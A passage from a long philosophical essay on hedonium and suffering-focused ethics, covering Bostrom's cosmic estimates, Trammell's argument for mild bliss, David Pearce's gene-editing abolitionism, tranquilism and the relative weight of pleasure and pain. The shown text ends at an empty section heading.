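*Superintelligence* contains the larger and more famous figure of at least 10^58 human lives. Bostrom reaches it in four steps.

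1. Probes at 99 per cent of light speed can reach about 10^20 stars.
2. A Dyson swarm around each star can power computers that perform 10^47 operations per second.
3. A star shines for about 10^18 seconds, or some 30 billion years, so the total is 10^85 operations.
4. Emulating a brain takes 10^18 operations per second, which makes about 10^27 for a life of 100 years. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58.

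Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a range of 10^18 to 10^20 stars, assuming the observable universe contains no other intelligent civilisations. If there are others, we may have to share the stars with them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that if there are several other civilisations, they should already have filled our galaxy with self-copying probes. We have not noticed any, which is some evidence that we are alone, though it could also mean that such probes are harder to build than Armstrong and Sandberg suppose.

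The second step is more speculative than the first because it relies on a nanomechanical computer, which nobody has built, working close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* uses Bostrom's older figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star, which alone would cut the total from 10^58 lives to 10^53. It estimates that a brain needs 10^16 operations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse, but doubts that 100 operations could faithfully simulate a synapse. Bostrom thinks the number of lives is probably larger than his estimate, because a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool and compute more with the same energy.

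The largest uncertainty is whether emulated people would feel anything. If Pearce is right that digital computers cannot feel anything, the 10^58 emulated lives would contain no pleasure. Biological people would still be possible, and Bostrom and colleagues put their number at around 10^35, which is smaller by a factor of 10^23.

These are also counts of human lives, and hedonium would contain none. A hedonist would do better to start with the available energy. A star like the Sun gives off roughly 10^26 joules per second, so 10^20 such stars shining for 10^18 seconds would supply about 10^64 joules. The total bliss is this energy multiplied by what Shulman calls hedons per joule, for which nobody has a figure.

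### How intense the pleasure should be

The economist Philip Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that robots trying to maximise total welfare would fill the universe with mediocre experiences, whereas most descriptions of hedonium assume that it would feel as good as anything possibly can. He assumes that each further step in the intensity of an experience takes more resources than the one before. Once the robots have made one planet moderately pleasant, they can therefore do more good by starting on another than by perfecting the first. "Potatium" is presumably a nod to "muzak and potatoes", Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.

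Suppose that energy is the limited resource and that a mind with pleasure of intensity h uses c(h) units of it. The pleasure per unit of energy is then h/c(h). Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives c′(h) = c(h)/h. At the best intensity, adding a little more pleasure to an existing mind takes as much energy per unit of pleasure as that mind uses on average. Below that intensity, extra energy produces more pleasure when used to intensify existing minds, and above it, when used to make more minds.

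As an invented example, suppose a mind with pleasure of intensity h uses c(h) = 1 + h² units of energy, 1 to run at all and h² to produce the pleasure. The condition becomes 2h = (1 + h²)/h, so h = 1. A mind at this intensity uses 2 units of energy and yields 0.5 units of pleasure for each. A mind at h = 3 feels three times as good but uses 10 units of energy, so it yields only 0.3 per unit. With 100 units of energy, one can run 50 of the milder minds, for a total of 50 units of pleasure, or 10 of the more intense ones, for a total of 30. Since hedonium is by definition the most efficient material, it would consist of the milder minds.

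How mild the pleasure would be depends on the fixed amount of resources needed to run a mind. If that amount is 100 units instead of 1, the best intensity rises to h = 10. If it is zero, efficiency is 1/h, which keeps rising as h approaches zero, so the ideal is a boundless number of barely pleased minds. The result also depends on how resource use grows with intensity. If c(h) = 1 + h, each extra unit of pleasure takes the same amount of resources, so efficiency always rises with intensity and the usual picture of hedonium is correct.

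Nobody has measured such a curve, even for people, and measuring one for hedonium would face the problem of comparing pleasures between different kinds of mind. Trammell's argument therefore shows only that the most efficient bliss could be mild.

Trammell adds that if the robots have only limited time to work, spreading through space brings diminishing returns, and they would generally make each place better than they would with unlimited time. A probe launched near the end of that time would arrive too late to do much good, so the robots should instead improve the planets they already have.

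Greater intensity also becomes efficient whenever something other than energy runs short. Suppose the example above still has 100 units of energy but only enough material for 10 minds. Running them all at h = 1 would use 20 units and leave 80 unused, for a total pleasure of 10. Giving each mind 10 units raises its intensity to 3 and the total to 30, the highest possible. Cosmic expansion does not create this kind of shortage by itself, because it limits matter and energy together. If each star system has enough material to divide its energy among very many minds, the efficient intensity is the same whether the probes reach one galaxy or four billion.

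## The abolitionist alternative of life on gradients of bliss

Trammell's robots look for the most efficient way to turn matter and energy into pleasure. Pearce instead wants to rewrite the genes that set mood in existing people and animals, so that even their worst experiences feel good.

### Genes instead of electrodes or drugs

Pearce and Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, compare three ways of doing this. The first is to put electrodes into the brain's reward circuits. Rats that can stimulate these circuits by pressing a lever do so until they collapse from exhaustion, and the effect hardly wears off. Most people find the idea repulsive, partly because it seems to make a mockery of human relationships and culture. The second is a perfect pleasure drug, an improved version of the soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. No such drug exists, and the opioid system, which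 has the most influence on mood, is also the one most involved in addiction. Even a perfect drug would have to be given to every child from birth. Pearce therefore treats drugs as a stopgap and prefers the third way, genome reform, in which parents choose genes that give their children a high hedonic set-point.

In social-media posts, Pearce (2026) suggests that changing about a dozen genes could make unpleasant experience trivial. He admits that this would be hard because mood depends on many genes, a single gene can have several effects, and surroundings matter too. He wants researchers to study people like Jo Cameron, whose rare mutations leave her almost free of pain and anxiety.

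Pearce places today's moods on a scale from −10 to +10, with hedonic zero in the middle, and those of an edited civilisation between +70 and +100. Someone at +70 could tell that something had gone wrong because +100 feels so much better, but she would still feel far better than anyone does now. The numbers are schematic, since nobody can measure pleasure on such a scale.

The programme includes wild animals. Pearce would alter them using gene drives, engineered genes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, and so can spread even when they make survival harder. Predators would become plant-eaters, and fertility control would replace starvation as the limit on population. In 1995 he guessed that the last unpleasant experience would occur in some obscure sea creature a few centuries later. Gene drives could reverse that order, and in his interview with Joy he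 imagines fast-breeding sea animals losing the capacity to suffer first and humans who refuse gene editing losing it last.

Pearce told Joy that suffering will probably last at least several more centuries, because the old genes will persist unless every prospective parent agrees to editing. In 2026 he is less settled on the timescale, calling recent progress in AI a "game-changer" for it in one posting but still expecting centuries in another.

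### What people would keep

Pearce's main argument to the public is that people can feel much better without changing what they care about. Suppose, for example, that moods today range from −10 to +10, and editing turns each mood w into 85 + 1.5w. The new range is 70 to 100. If seeing an old friend feels like +6 today, an evening alone like +1 and a quarrel with the friend like −4, they would become 94, 86.5 and 79. The order stays the same, and the gaps are 50% larger. Someone who follows these differences would still visit her friend and want to make up after a quarrel.

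The formula is invented, but any conversion that keeps the order has the same effect on choices of this kind. Choices that risk death would change, however. Suppose a climb lifts a mountaineer's day from +2 to +8 before editing and from 88 to 97 afterwards. The gain rises from 6 to 9, but each ordinary day she might lose by falling is now worth 88 instead of 2. If she weighs only her own pleasure, she will accept much less danger than before, even though she likes climbing as much as ever.

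Pearce says that virtue theorists, deontologists and religious believers can all raise their set-points and keep their values and relationships. Unlike someone who enters Nozick's experience machine, a person with a higher set-point can carry on with her old life. He tells Christians that the programme would fulfil Isaiah's prophecy of the wolf living with the lamb. To secular audiences he cites the World Health Organization's constitution, which defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. His favourite precedent is surgical anaesthesia. As he reminded Raal, it became standard without agreement among moral philosophers.

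The argument works less well for people who value some suffering. Pearce quotes one such critic, Alex Steiner, who calls removing all negative experience an "amputation". Steiner would reduce the worst suffering but keep enough for tragedy, the blues and overcoming hardship. Even Magnus Vinding, a sympathetic writer who edited one of Pearce's books, would keep some capacity for suffering. By Pearce's account, Vinding wants our successors to remember why preventing severe suffering matters. Pearce replies that people can feel great urgency without feeling bad, and that AI will produce masterpieces without anguished artists. Neither reply would satisfy someone who thinks grief is the right response to a death, because she would keep her values after the editing but could no longer live up to them.

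Pearce told Joy that a higher set-point need not change anyone's values, but added that this is "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and that in practice the change will transform life beyond our imagination. The promise that people can keep their values therefore applies better to the first few edits than to the civilisation he hopes will follow.

### Why a negative utilitarian wants bliss

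Pearce makes this appeal to people with many different values, but his own ethics is much narrower. He is a negative utilitarian, and says he learned from Wikipedia that he was the "lexical" kind, who considers happiness only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. He illustrates the view with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. He would walk away from Omelas however happy its citizens were.

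Pearce also imagines a genie who offers to make one person's pleasure grow super-exponentially if another person's suffering grows exponentially. A classical utilitarian has to accept, because the pleasure eventually exceeds the suffering by any given margin. Pearce finds the bargain obscene and would refuse it.

Negative utilitarianism gives no obvious reason to aim for +70 when +1 already contains no suffering. Pearce answers that a negative utilitarian wants to remove even disappointment, boredom and the faintest regret that life might have been better. He told Joy that, other things being equal, this favours making life as wonderful as possible.

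The answer supports raising the hedonic floor above zero, but not as far as he wants. If disappointment feels bad, it lies below hedonic zero, so any floor above zero removes it. In a civilisation with moods from +1 to +10, nobody would mind missing +100, because minding would itself be an experience below zero. A higher floor might still be useful as a safety margin in case the editing went slightly wrong, but such caution doesn't require superhuman bliss.

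In 2026 Pearce says that he doesn't think anyone is obliged to keep raising the level of happiness. He expects it to rise anyway, because people who can choose their own mood, and their children's, will choose a better one. He also has a tactical reason for talking about bliss. The phrase "ending suffering" alarms people who worry about human extinction, and a picture of paradise reassures them that he isn't proposing extinction.

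### Which utilitarian threatens civilisation

The usual charge against negative utilitarians is that they would welcome the end of the world. Pearce turns this charge against classical utilitarians, as he did with Ord. He also claims, more broadly, that we may be assessing long-term existential risk the wrong way round. By existential risk he means a threat to the survival of intelligent life.

Pearce argues that negative utilitarians have good reason to keep humanity alive for now, because only humans or their successors can end the suffering of wild animals. Once that suffering has ended, negative utilitarians have no further duties, but classical utilitarians would still have to convert the remaining blissful civilisation into utilitronium. In 2026 he wrote that classical utilitarianism is inconsistent with long-term human survival.

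Pearce adds that suffering is itself a source of existential risk. If the recipe for a universally lethal pathogen became public, he thinks only permanent totalitarian surveillance might stop someone from using it, and even that would probably fail. He argues that people who were happy by nature would not think of using it. This seems too hopeful, because people can do terrible things by mistake or out of conviction as well as out of misery. The classical utilitarian in Pearce's own story destroys a civilisation to increase its bliss.

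Pearce's reversal is more convincing for the distant future than for the present. A classical utilitarian threatens civilisation only if someone works out how to make hedonium, while a negative utilitarian has a reason to end all life for as long as suffering continues, which by Pearce's estimate means centuries. During those centuries, a classical utilitarian who expects a happy future has a strong reason to protect humanity. Pearce told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

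Classical utilitarians can also deny that conversion would be a catastrophe. If pleasure is the only good, replacing a civilisation with something much happier is an improvement, and calling it an existential risk assumes that the civilisation has some further value. Pearce rejects that assumption, writing that nothing would matter in a world without pleasant or unpleasant feeling. People who love civilisation for its own sake may therefore have a reason to fear conversion that Pearce's theory doesn't give him.

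### Pearce's sympathy for hedonium

Pearce often sounds close to accepting the shockwave. He believes that agony reveals its badness to whoever feels it, and he admitted to Raal that bliss then seems to reveal its goodness. He called this a critical challenge for negative utilitarianism. When Raal said he would choose a utilitronium shockwave over a lifeless universe, Pearce answered "Me too", but went on to recommend alternatives that would preserve civilisation.

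Pearce's 2026 postings go further. He describes classical utilitarianism as the only credible way to give value a place in the natural world. He suspects that evolution misleads us into preferring a diversity of lives to endless hedonium. He was discussing a theory by MacAskill and Christian Tarsney that bears on which is better. He says that uniform bliss looks monotonous from the outside, but that what matters is how existence feels from the inside. Elsewhere he refers to "my view that matter and energy should be optimized to hedonium" and says that his own mortal remains would be better converted into it.

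These remarks fit the lexical view, which favours hedonium once suffering is gone, better than they fit Pearce's reversal. Even if nobody has a duty to build hedonium, he has no reason to hope that nobody builds it. As a practical compromise, he suggests surrounding a preserved civilisation with hedonium, since the idea of coercive bliss upsets people.

In May 2025 Joy asked Pearce whether humans or human-like minds had any place in the future. Pearce said no, and added that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired", along with the rest of the animal kingdom. He used the same phrase about Darwinian life a year later, in a post on the naturalist David Attenborough's hundredth birthday.

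Pearce uses "retired" for predators and mosquitoes to mean that they disappear peacefully, without being slaughtered. Applied to humans, the word could mean that later generations replace us through gene editing. He also writes that no one should be forced to be happy. That reading makes the remark less menacing, but it still implies a much bigger change than waking up in a better mood.

### Preservation as a principle and as a strategy

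Abolitionists agree about ending suffering, but they can have different reasons for wanting people to survive the process. Some value existing persons for their own sake. Many transhumanists, as Pearce describes them, love life and fear death more than anything else. For them, abolition is meant to benefit particular people and would be pointless if they died in the process. Others mainly want to end suffering, and choose genome reform because the public might accept it.

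The two differ when politics is no obstacle. Suppose someone could painlessly replace every living person overnight with a blissful successor, and nobody would ever fear it or find out. Abolitionists who value persons for their own sake would object as strongly as before, while those who support preservation only as a strategy would no longer have a reason to object.

Pearce gives mostly strategic reasons for focusing on gradients of bliss. In 2026 he says that he does so partly because they may appeal more to a conservative audience. He calls advocating omnicide, the killing of everyone, a dangerous distraction, because it turns potential allies into enemies and could not win political support. He tells efilists, who want all sentient life to end so that suffering does too, that he is as convinced as they are of the evils of Darwinian life, but that only genetic solutions will ever be socially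 credible.

Efilists reply, in a passage Pearce quotes from their *Efilist Argument Library*, that genome reform could take centuries or longer, and that billions of beings would suffer in the meantime without having agreed to it. If suffering is all that matters, this is a serious objection. Pearce can answer, probably correctly, that a campaign for extinction would fail and leave even more suffering behind. But that answer would not apply if someone acquired the means to end all life without needing anyone's support.

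### Whether ending all life would be permitted

Suppose the programme has succeeded and nobody can feel anything below hedonic zero. Three futures are then possible.

| Future | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly | None | None |
| Civilisation continues on gradients of bliss | None | Great |
| Hedonium replaces civilisation | None | Greatest |

A negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight ranks hedonium, the blissful civilisation and the empty universe equally. She has no duties left, so she may leave the civilisation alone or destroy it. A lexical negative utilitarian ranks hedonium first, the civilisation second and the empty universe last. If she must choose the best future available, she may not kill everyone, but she has to build the hedonium. If her duties ended when suffering did, she need not build it, but all three futures are permitted. Pearce's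 reversal relies on this second reading, which permits painlessly annihilating his blissful civilisation just as it permits converting it into hedonium.

Pearce could add a rule that nobody has to increase happiness but nobody may reduce it. That would forbid annihilation without requiring hedonium. It would still allow someone to convert the civilisation into hedonium against its citizens' wishes, since conversion increases happiness. The rule is also not part of the lexical view, so he would need a separate argument for it.

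Pearce considers a blissful utopia in which one person faces a single pinprick, and asks whether a negative utilitarian should painlessly obliterate everyone to prevent it. He argues that she should not, because dread of being obliterated would cause far more suffering than the pinprick. He concludes that the pinprick should go ahead so that everyone can feel safe. He concedes that this defence needs more work, and in 2026 he called the pinprick case the strongest argument against pure negative utilitarianism.

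The defence works today because people can feel dread, but it stops working once his own programme succeeds. If moods ranged from +70 to +100, news of a planned annihilation might lower someone's mood from 95 to 75, which is not suffering, and a secret plan wouldn't lower it at all.

The position gets worse if there is any chance that suffering could return, because a surviving civilisation then has some expected suffering and an empty universe has none. Pearce wants several layers of genetic safeguards to make unpleasant experience physiologically impossible, but no engineer can promise that the chance of its return is exactly zero. Even if the risk is a one-in-a-billion chance of a single pinprick, a lexical negative utilitarian who goes by expected suffering cannot let any amount of happiness outweigh it. She then has to end the civilisation, unless its survival prevents more suffering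 somewhere else.

A civilisation free of suffering might still prevent suffering on other planets. If life has evolved there, Pearce thinks the civilisation would have a duty to send rescue missions to the animals. He tentatively believes that such life is rare, which makes the expected reduction in suffering smaller, though it could still exceed a billionth of a pinprick. But the rescuers need not be conscious. Pearce holds that digital computers feel nothing, so machines could patrol the universe after everyone in the civilisation had died. He could answer that machines with no experience of pain can't be trusted to recognise it, and he does say that they would not understand what they were doing. That would be an argument for keeping some conscious guardians, but not a whole civilisation.

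A rule against killing people who want to live would protect the civilisation much better. Abolitionists who value persons for their own sake already accept such a rule, and it would forbid both converting people into hedonium and ending all life. A strict negative utilitarian can support it only while breaking it would cause more suffering than keeping it.

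## The suffering-focused view of a universe full of pleasure

If probes turned the planets of a lifeless galaxy into hedonium, no one would lose a life or a home, so the only question would be how much the new pleasure is worth. Classical utilitarians think it is worth an enormous amount. Most suffering-focused thinkers value it less, but they differ widely on how much less and why.

### What a blissful galaxy would be worth

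Lexical negative utilitarians such as Pearce would prefer the hedonium to the dead galaxy, but only because they use pleasure to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. In practice, such ties would almost never arise, because the probes and the starlight could be used for something else. If another use had any chance of preventing a single headache anywhere, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to choose it over making hedonium.

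In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor gives the new pleasure no value in itself, even as a tie-break. He proposes that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for the person having it if and only if she has no craving for change, and that stronger cravings make the moment worse. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different. It can come from thinking about something pleasant, as when a smoker longs for a cigarette, or from noticing something unpleasant, such as a tight shoe.

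A hedonist's scale runs from agony through zero to ecstasy. Gloor's scale instead starts at perfect and goes down as cravings get stronger, so deep meditation, absorption in a video game and the most intense ecstasy are equally good if none of them includes a craving. Gloor extends this to states with no experience at all. If a state is a problem only when somebody experiences it as one, then neither dreamless sleep nor never being born is a problem. On this view, a dead galaxy is already perfect, and converting it into hedonium adds nothing.

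Gloor takes these ideas from Buddhism and from Epicurus, who held that the best life is tranquil and also contains the greatest pleasures. Many commentators doubt that such an austere life could be so pleasant, but Voorhoeve defends Epicurus against them in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (2022). The Center for Reducing Suffering's *minimalist axiologies* (2024) develops a wider family of views that reject intrinsic positive value.

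To make tranquilism plausible, Gloor asks us to imagine lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. We could feel the most intense pleasure of our lives for two hours, but we would have to walk for a minute in the cold to reach it, and we would forget it all by morning. He thinks staying in bed is perfectly fine, while a hedonist has to call it a mistake.

Gloor also borrows an argument against John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Mill's critics answered that the fool doesn't notice anything missing, and Gloor says the same about someone who contentedly eats potatoes when she could have had pizza. This comparison is a little unfair to hedonists. Mill valued something in Socrates other than how Socrates felt, but the extra pleasure of the pizza is a feeling, so a hedonist can count it without appealing to anything beyond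 the experience.

Pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it, is some evidence for tranquilism. If their pain isn't bad, perhaps ordinary pain is bad only because we crave an end to it. Rawlette could instead explain the condition as a bodily sensation without the usual feeling of badness, and the patients' reports fit either account. Even if Gloor is right about pain, a hedonist can still say that pleasure is good.

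Tranquilism covers only the value of experiences. Gloor allows that achieving people's goals may matter too, and he doesn't think there is one goal that everybody has reason to share. If someone's deepest wish is to fill a galaxy with bliss, Gloor wouldn't say she is mistaken. But under tranquilism, she couldn't claim that creating the hedonium benefits it.

Other suffering-focused thinkers count pleasure as a good but give suffering more weight. In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is P − kS, where P is total pleasure, S is total suffering and k is a number greater than 1. If a galaxy contains only hedonium, S is zero and k makes no difference, so these thinkers value it as highly as a classical utilitarian does. The weight matters when creating hedonium involves some suffering or uses resources that could relieve suffering elsewhere.

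Some people also think happiness has diminishing returns. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who compares the world to a painting. He would very much like someone to clean the dirt off it, but he suspects enlarging it would eventually stop adding much. On this view, a blissful planet may be well worth making if it is the first, but almost worthless if a billion already exist.

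### Reasons to give suffering more weight

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two planets, one empty and one with 1,000 beings leading miserable lives. A traveller can either create a million happy beings on the empty planet or give the 1,000 the means to live happily. If a miserable life counts as −10 and a happy one as +10, helping the 1,000 raises the total by 20,000, while creating the million raises it by 10 million. A classical utilitarian would therefore create the million, but many people would help the 1,000 instead.

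They may only think that existing beings have a stronger claim on us than possible ones, but that preference disappears when the possible beings would suffer. Hardly anyone would create a million miserable beings to keep 1,000 existing ones happy. So we seem to care about possible suffering as much as actual suffering, but less about possible happiness than actual happiness. This asymmetry is hard to build into a consistent theory. If creating happy beings is neutral, someone who was going to create either a faintly contented galaxy or an ecstatic one would have no reason to choose the ecstatic one.

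Another thought experiment involves only people who already exist. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in flawless contentment, and in ten minutes their temple will collapse and kill them. Nobody can prevent this, but pressing a button would release a gas that fills their last minutes with euphoria and has no side effects. Pressing it seems kind but not important, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible. A classical utilitarian might suspect that status quo bias influences this intuition, because taking euphoria away from monks who already had it sounds worse than failing to provide it. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that this framing has some effect, but still thinks the monks would be fine without the gas.

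The same essay describes a choice that is closer to hedonium and dolorium. Someone resting in the shade on a beach decides that a swim is worth a barefoot walk over hot sand. In a second case, she controls a supercomputer that produces experiences, and can devote 10 per cent of it to moments of burning feet and 90 per cent to moments of swimming, with no memory or expectation of one moment in any other. It is much less clear that she should run this program, because whoever feels the sand never gets the swim. A classical utilitarian might reply that if personal identity is as shallow as Rawlette thinks, the woman swimming has no special link to her earlier self on the sand that could justify the earlier pain, so we should accept both trades or doubt both.

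Eric Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018) examines Jamie Mayerfeld's comparison of anaesthesia with an imaginary drug that causes pleasure as intense as the pain anaesthesia prevents. If pleasure and pain were equally important, the drug would be as great a discovery as anaesthesia, but few people think it would be. Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld that pain matters more, but sees a flaw in the test. He believes that no human pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, so the pleasure we imagine is probably too weak.

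Mathison prefers another of Mayerfeld's tests, which compares pains with each other. Twelve hours of extreme torture seems worse than a lifetime of bleak, low-level unhappiness, which suggests that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. The goodness of pleasure doesn't seem to rise this way, since he would not prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of good meals and back rubs.

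### Brains that never felt extreme pleasure

Classical utilitarians reply that humans are poor judges of how good pleasure can be. For our ancestors, a fatal injury ended all chance of further offspring, while a single sexual act added comparatively little to reproductive success. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman makes this point on Reflective Disequilibrium and sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures. In the comments, he suggests that a person who had felt both extremes would be less one-sided in their concern about pain.

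This reply is very effective against the imaginary drug, and it also weakens Mathison's preferred test, which still involves only human euphoria. It is less effective against the monks, because we can see that a contented person doesn't urgently need more pleasure without having to imagine unheard-of ecstasy.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* makes a similar argument. It quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who prioritizes suffering even over happiness that is clearly more intense. It also cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced many states of unusual bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive quantity. A few people's reports prove little, but they show that experiencing strong pleasure doesn't always change people's minds as Shulman expects.

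The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that most of us have never felt the worst suffering either, so ignorance of the extremes need not favour pleasure. It also suspects a bias in the other direction, because Thomas Metzinger argues that evolution gave us an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living, which could lead us to believe that happiness makes up for suffering. If both biases are real, they make our intuitions about the value of a blissful universe less reliable. But that is no reason to assume that pleasure and pain count equally. In a passage Mathison quotes, G. E. Moore warned that we have no right to expect ethical truths to be symmetrical.

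### Whether enough bliss can make up for torture

Even if suffering counts 10 times or a million times as much as pleasure, a large enough quantity of hedonium can still compensate for any amount of torture. *The weight of suffering*, by the philosopher Mogensen, examines an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. The argument has two main premises.

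1. Some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives one adds to the world, adding enough bad lives with them makes the outcome worse, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

Adding a vast number of happy lives together with enough slightly bad ones is worse than adding nobody. Replacing the slightly bad lives with the terrible ones from premise 1 makes the outcome even worse. The same terrible lives would have this effect however many happy lives were added. Given some further principles about how to compare populations, it follows that no amount of happiness could compensate for those terrible lives.

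Classical utilitarians reject premise 1. They add up suffering, so a large enough number of slightly bad lives must be worse than any fixed number of terrible ones. An EA Forum post, *against negative utilitarianism*, supports them with the example of someone scalded in boiling water. As the temperature drops a little at a time, the agony eventually becomes a slight inconvenience. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to pick a point on the way down where no amount of the slightly milder pain could be as bad as the pain just above it, and no such point looks plausible.

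The post also quotes an answer from Simon Knutsson, a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused views, who notes that each additional unit of happiness might add less value than the last. As an invented example, let H units of happiness be worth 100H/(H + 1,000). A thousand units are worth 50 and a million 99.9, but no amount is worth 100. So no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering with a badness of 100, even though badness rises smoothly with the temperature of the water.

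This formula has a drawback for large civilisations. Suppose every citizen is blissful apart from one pinprick with a badness of 0.001. Once there are 100,000 citizens, the pinpricks add up to 100 and outweigh everyone's happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that most people would reject a rule that makes it bad to add almost perfectly happy beings to an already happy world. Avoiding this would require stopping minor pains from adding up without limit, which brings back the problem of where to put the threshold.

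### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman guesses that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, or H = D, where H is hedons per joule and D is dolors per joule. On Reflective Disequilibrium, he reasons that pleasure and pain both need links to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, which should make similar demands on the hardware. Evolution's reasons for strong pain don't apply, because the designers of hedonium would set pleasure to its maximum and would not need it to steer an animal towards having offspring. If H = D, a hedonistic utilitarian can welcome a future in which she expects only moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

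The writer Gwern objected in the comments that a body has far more ways of being dead than of being healthy, and that pain is easy to cause by stimulating a nerve, while pleasure is hard to produce. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, Gwern argued, pleasure should be harder to produce in any kind of mind. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to disorder because the link was useful, and that a designer need not do the same.

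The next comment pointed out that some minds have goals in the outside world. Arranging the world to satisfy those goals takes energy. This is a problem for a preference utilitarian, who has to satisfy them, but not for hedonium, which only has to feel good.

Knutsson (2017) objects mainly that nobody has explained what H and D count, and does not claim that pain is more efficient. He asks whether a joule could produce more "fearons", units of fear, or more "pridons", units of pride. The question has no answer until someone specifies how much fear equals a given amount of pride, and he thinks pleasure and pain may be no easier to compare.

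One academic proposal is to measure pleasure and pain in units of the smallest difference a subject can notice. This unit is vague for people and even vaguer for fish. A machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might get a huge score without seeming to suffer very much.

In a short video, a utilitarian who posts as Benthamite suggests another definition. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the brain that would suffer most, built from the same number. We can then at least ask whether one of these brains matters more than the other. But the definition guarantees that pleasure and pain are equally efficient per particle, so it can't help test Shulman's guess.

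Knutsson also observes that H and D don't account for how hard it is to make the hardware and its software. Pain machines might be cheaper or easier to build even if the finished products were equally efficient. There could then be far more dolorium than we would expect from H = D.

Equal efficiency also doesn't mean equal intensity. In the earlier example from Trammell's argument, the most efficient minds feel pleasure of intensity 1 and yield 0.5 units of it per unit of energy. Suppose that a mind with pain of intensity s uses 10 + s²/10 units of energy. The most efficient intensity is then 10, and the yield is again 0.5. With 100 units of energy, 50 mildly happy minds could run, or five minds in pain ten times as intense. The total pleasure of the 50 would equal the total pain of the five. If Mayerfeld and Mathison are right that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, the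 five minds in pain would still matter far more.

The Center for Reducing Suffering questions the assumption that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. If no experience is better than being completely undisturbed, pain has no positive counterpart for a designer to maximise. The Center also questions Shulman's remark that great pains combined with much greater pleasures could be "satisfying on balance". Someone in unbearable pain may insist that nothing could make up for it. Calling the outcome good because the total is favourable overrides her judgement, while not making hedonium overrides no one's. A classical utilitarian can accept all of this and still think the total is what matters.

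### A million units of hedonium and one of dolorium

Suppose the new galaxy contains a million units of hedonium and, by accident, one unit of dolorium. Assume Shulman is right, so each unit of hedonium produces one unit of pleasure and the dolorium produces one unit of pain.

| Weight on suffering | Pleasure minus weighted suffering | Compared with a dead galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (classical) | 999,999 | Better |
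| 10 | 999,990 | Better |
| Lexical | Not applicable: any suffering decides the matter | Worse |

Someone with a weight of 10 hardly differs from a classical utilitarian here, and would oppose the project only if dolorium were more than 100,000 times as efficient as hedonium. A lexical negative utilitarian opposes it whatever the efficiencies are. So does a tranquilist who looks only at experiences, since on that view the hedonium has no value and the dolorium is full of craving.

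The weight of 10 matters much more when the project might turn the whole galaxy into dolorium instead of hedonium. Let p be the chance of that. With H = D, the expected value per unit of material is (1 − p) − kp, which is positive only if p is less than 1/(1 + k). A classical utilitarian would therefore accept any risk below 50 per cent. At a weight of 10, the limit is about 9 per cent. A lexical negative utilitarian would accept no risk.

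### What better measurement could settle

If dolorium turned out to be twice as efficient as hedonium, the limit at a weight of 10 would fall from about 9 to just under 5 per cent, so someone facing a 7 per cent risk would need to know which figure was right. Once people agreed on a unit, engineers could in principle compare the two materials to find out whether dolorium is easier to build, and perhaps how intense each feeling can become.

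Engineers could not measure k. Southan, in his *Summary* of Mogensen's paper, notes that even if we knew exactly how much happiness and suffering a future would contain, we would still have to decide how to weigh them. Similarly, a hedonist and a tranquilist could agree about everything a block of hedonium feels and still disagree about whether making it was worthwhile.

The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because only the product of k and D/H affects the calculation. Someone with a weight of 10 who believes that H = D will make the same choices about hedonium and dolorium as a classical utilitarian who believes that pain is ten times as efficient as pleasure. For this reason, Knutsson warns against classifying utilitarians by the trades they would accept between the two materials. Better measurement would remove the disagreement about efficiency and show how much of the dispute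 is moral.

Shulman hopes that people who had felt both extremes could judge the weight more fairly. But their verdict might depend on when we asked them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in an experience machine. Some people would accept the torture. During that week they would almost certainly regret their choice and want the torture to stop no matter what. After a few years of bliss they might decide it had been worth it, and another week of torture could change their minds again.

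## Whether minds need varying pleasure or could run on a constant maximum

Hedonium is usually pictured as matter that stays at one level of pleasure for as long as its energy lasts. Pearce argues that no intelligent mind could live like this, because a feeling that never changes carries no information, so a mind in constant bliss could not learn from its mistakes, choose between actions or look after itself. If he is right, life on gradients of bliss can do things that hedonium cannot, regardless of which is more valuable.

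### A compass stuck on north

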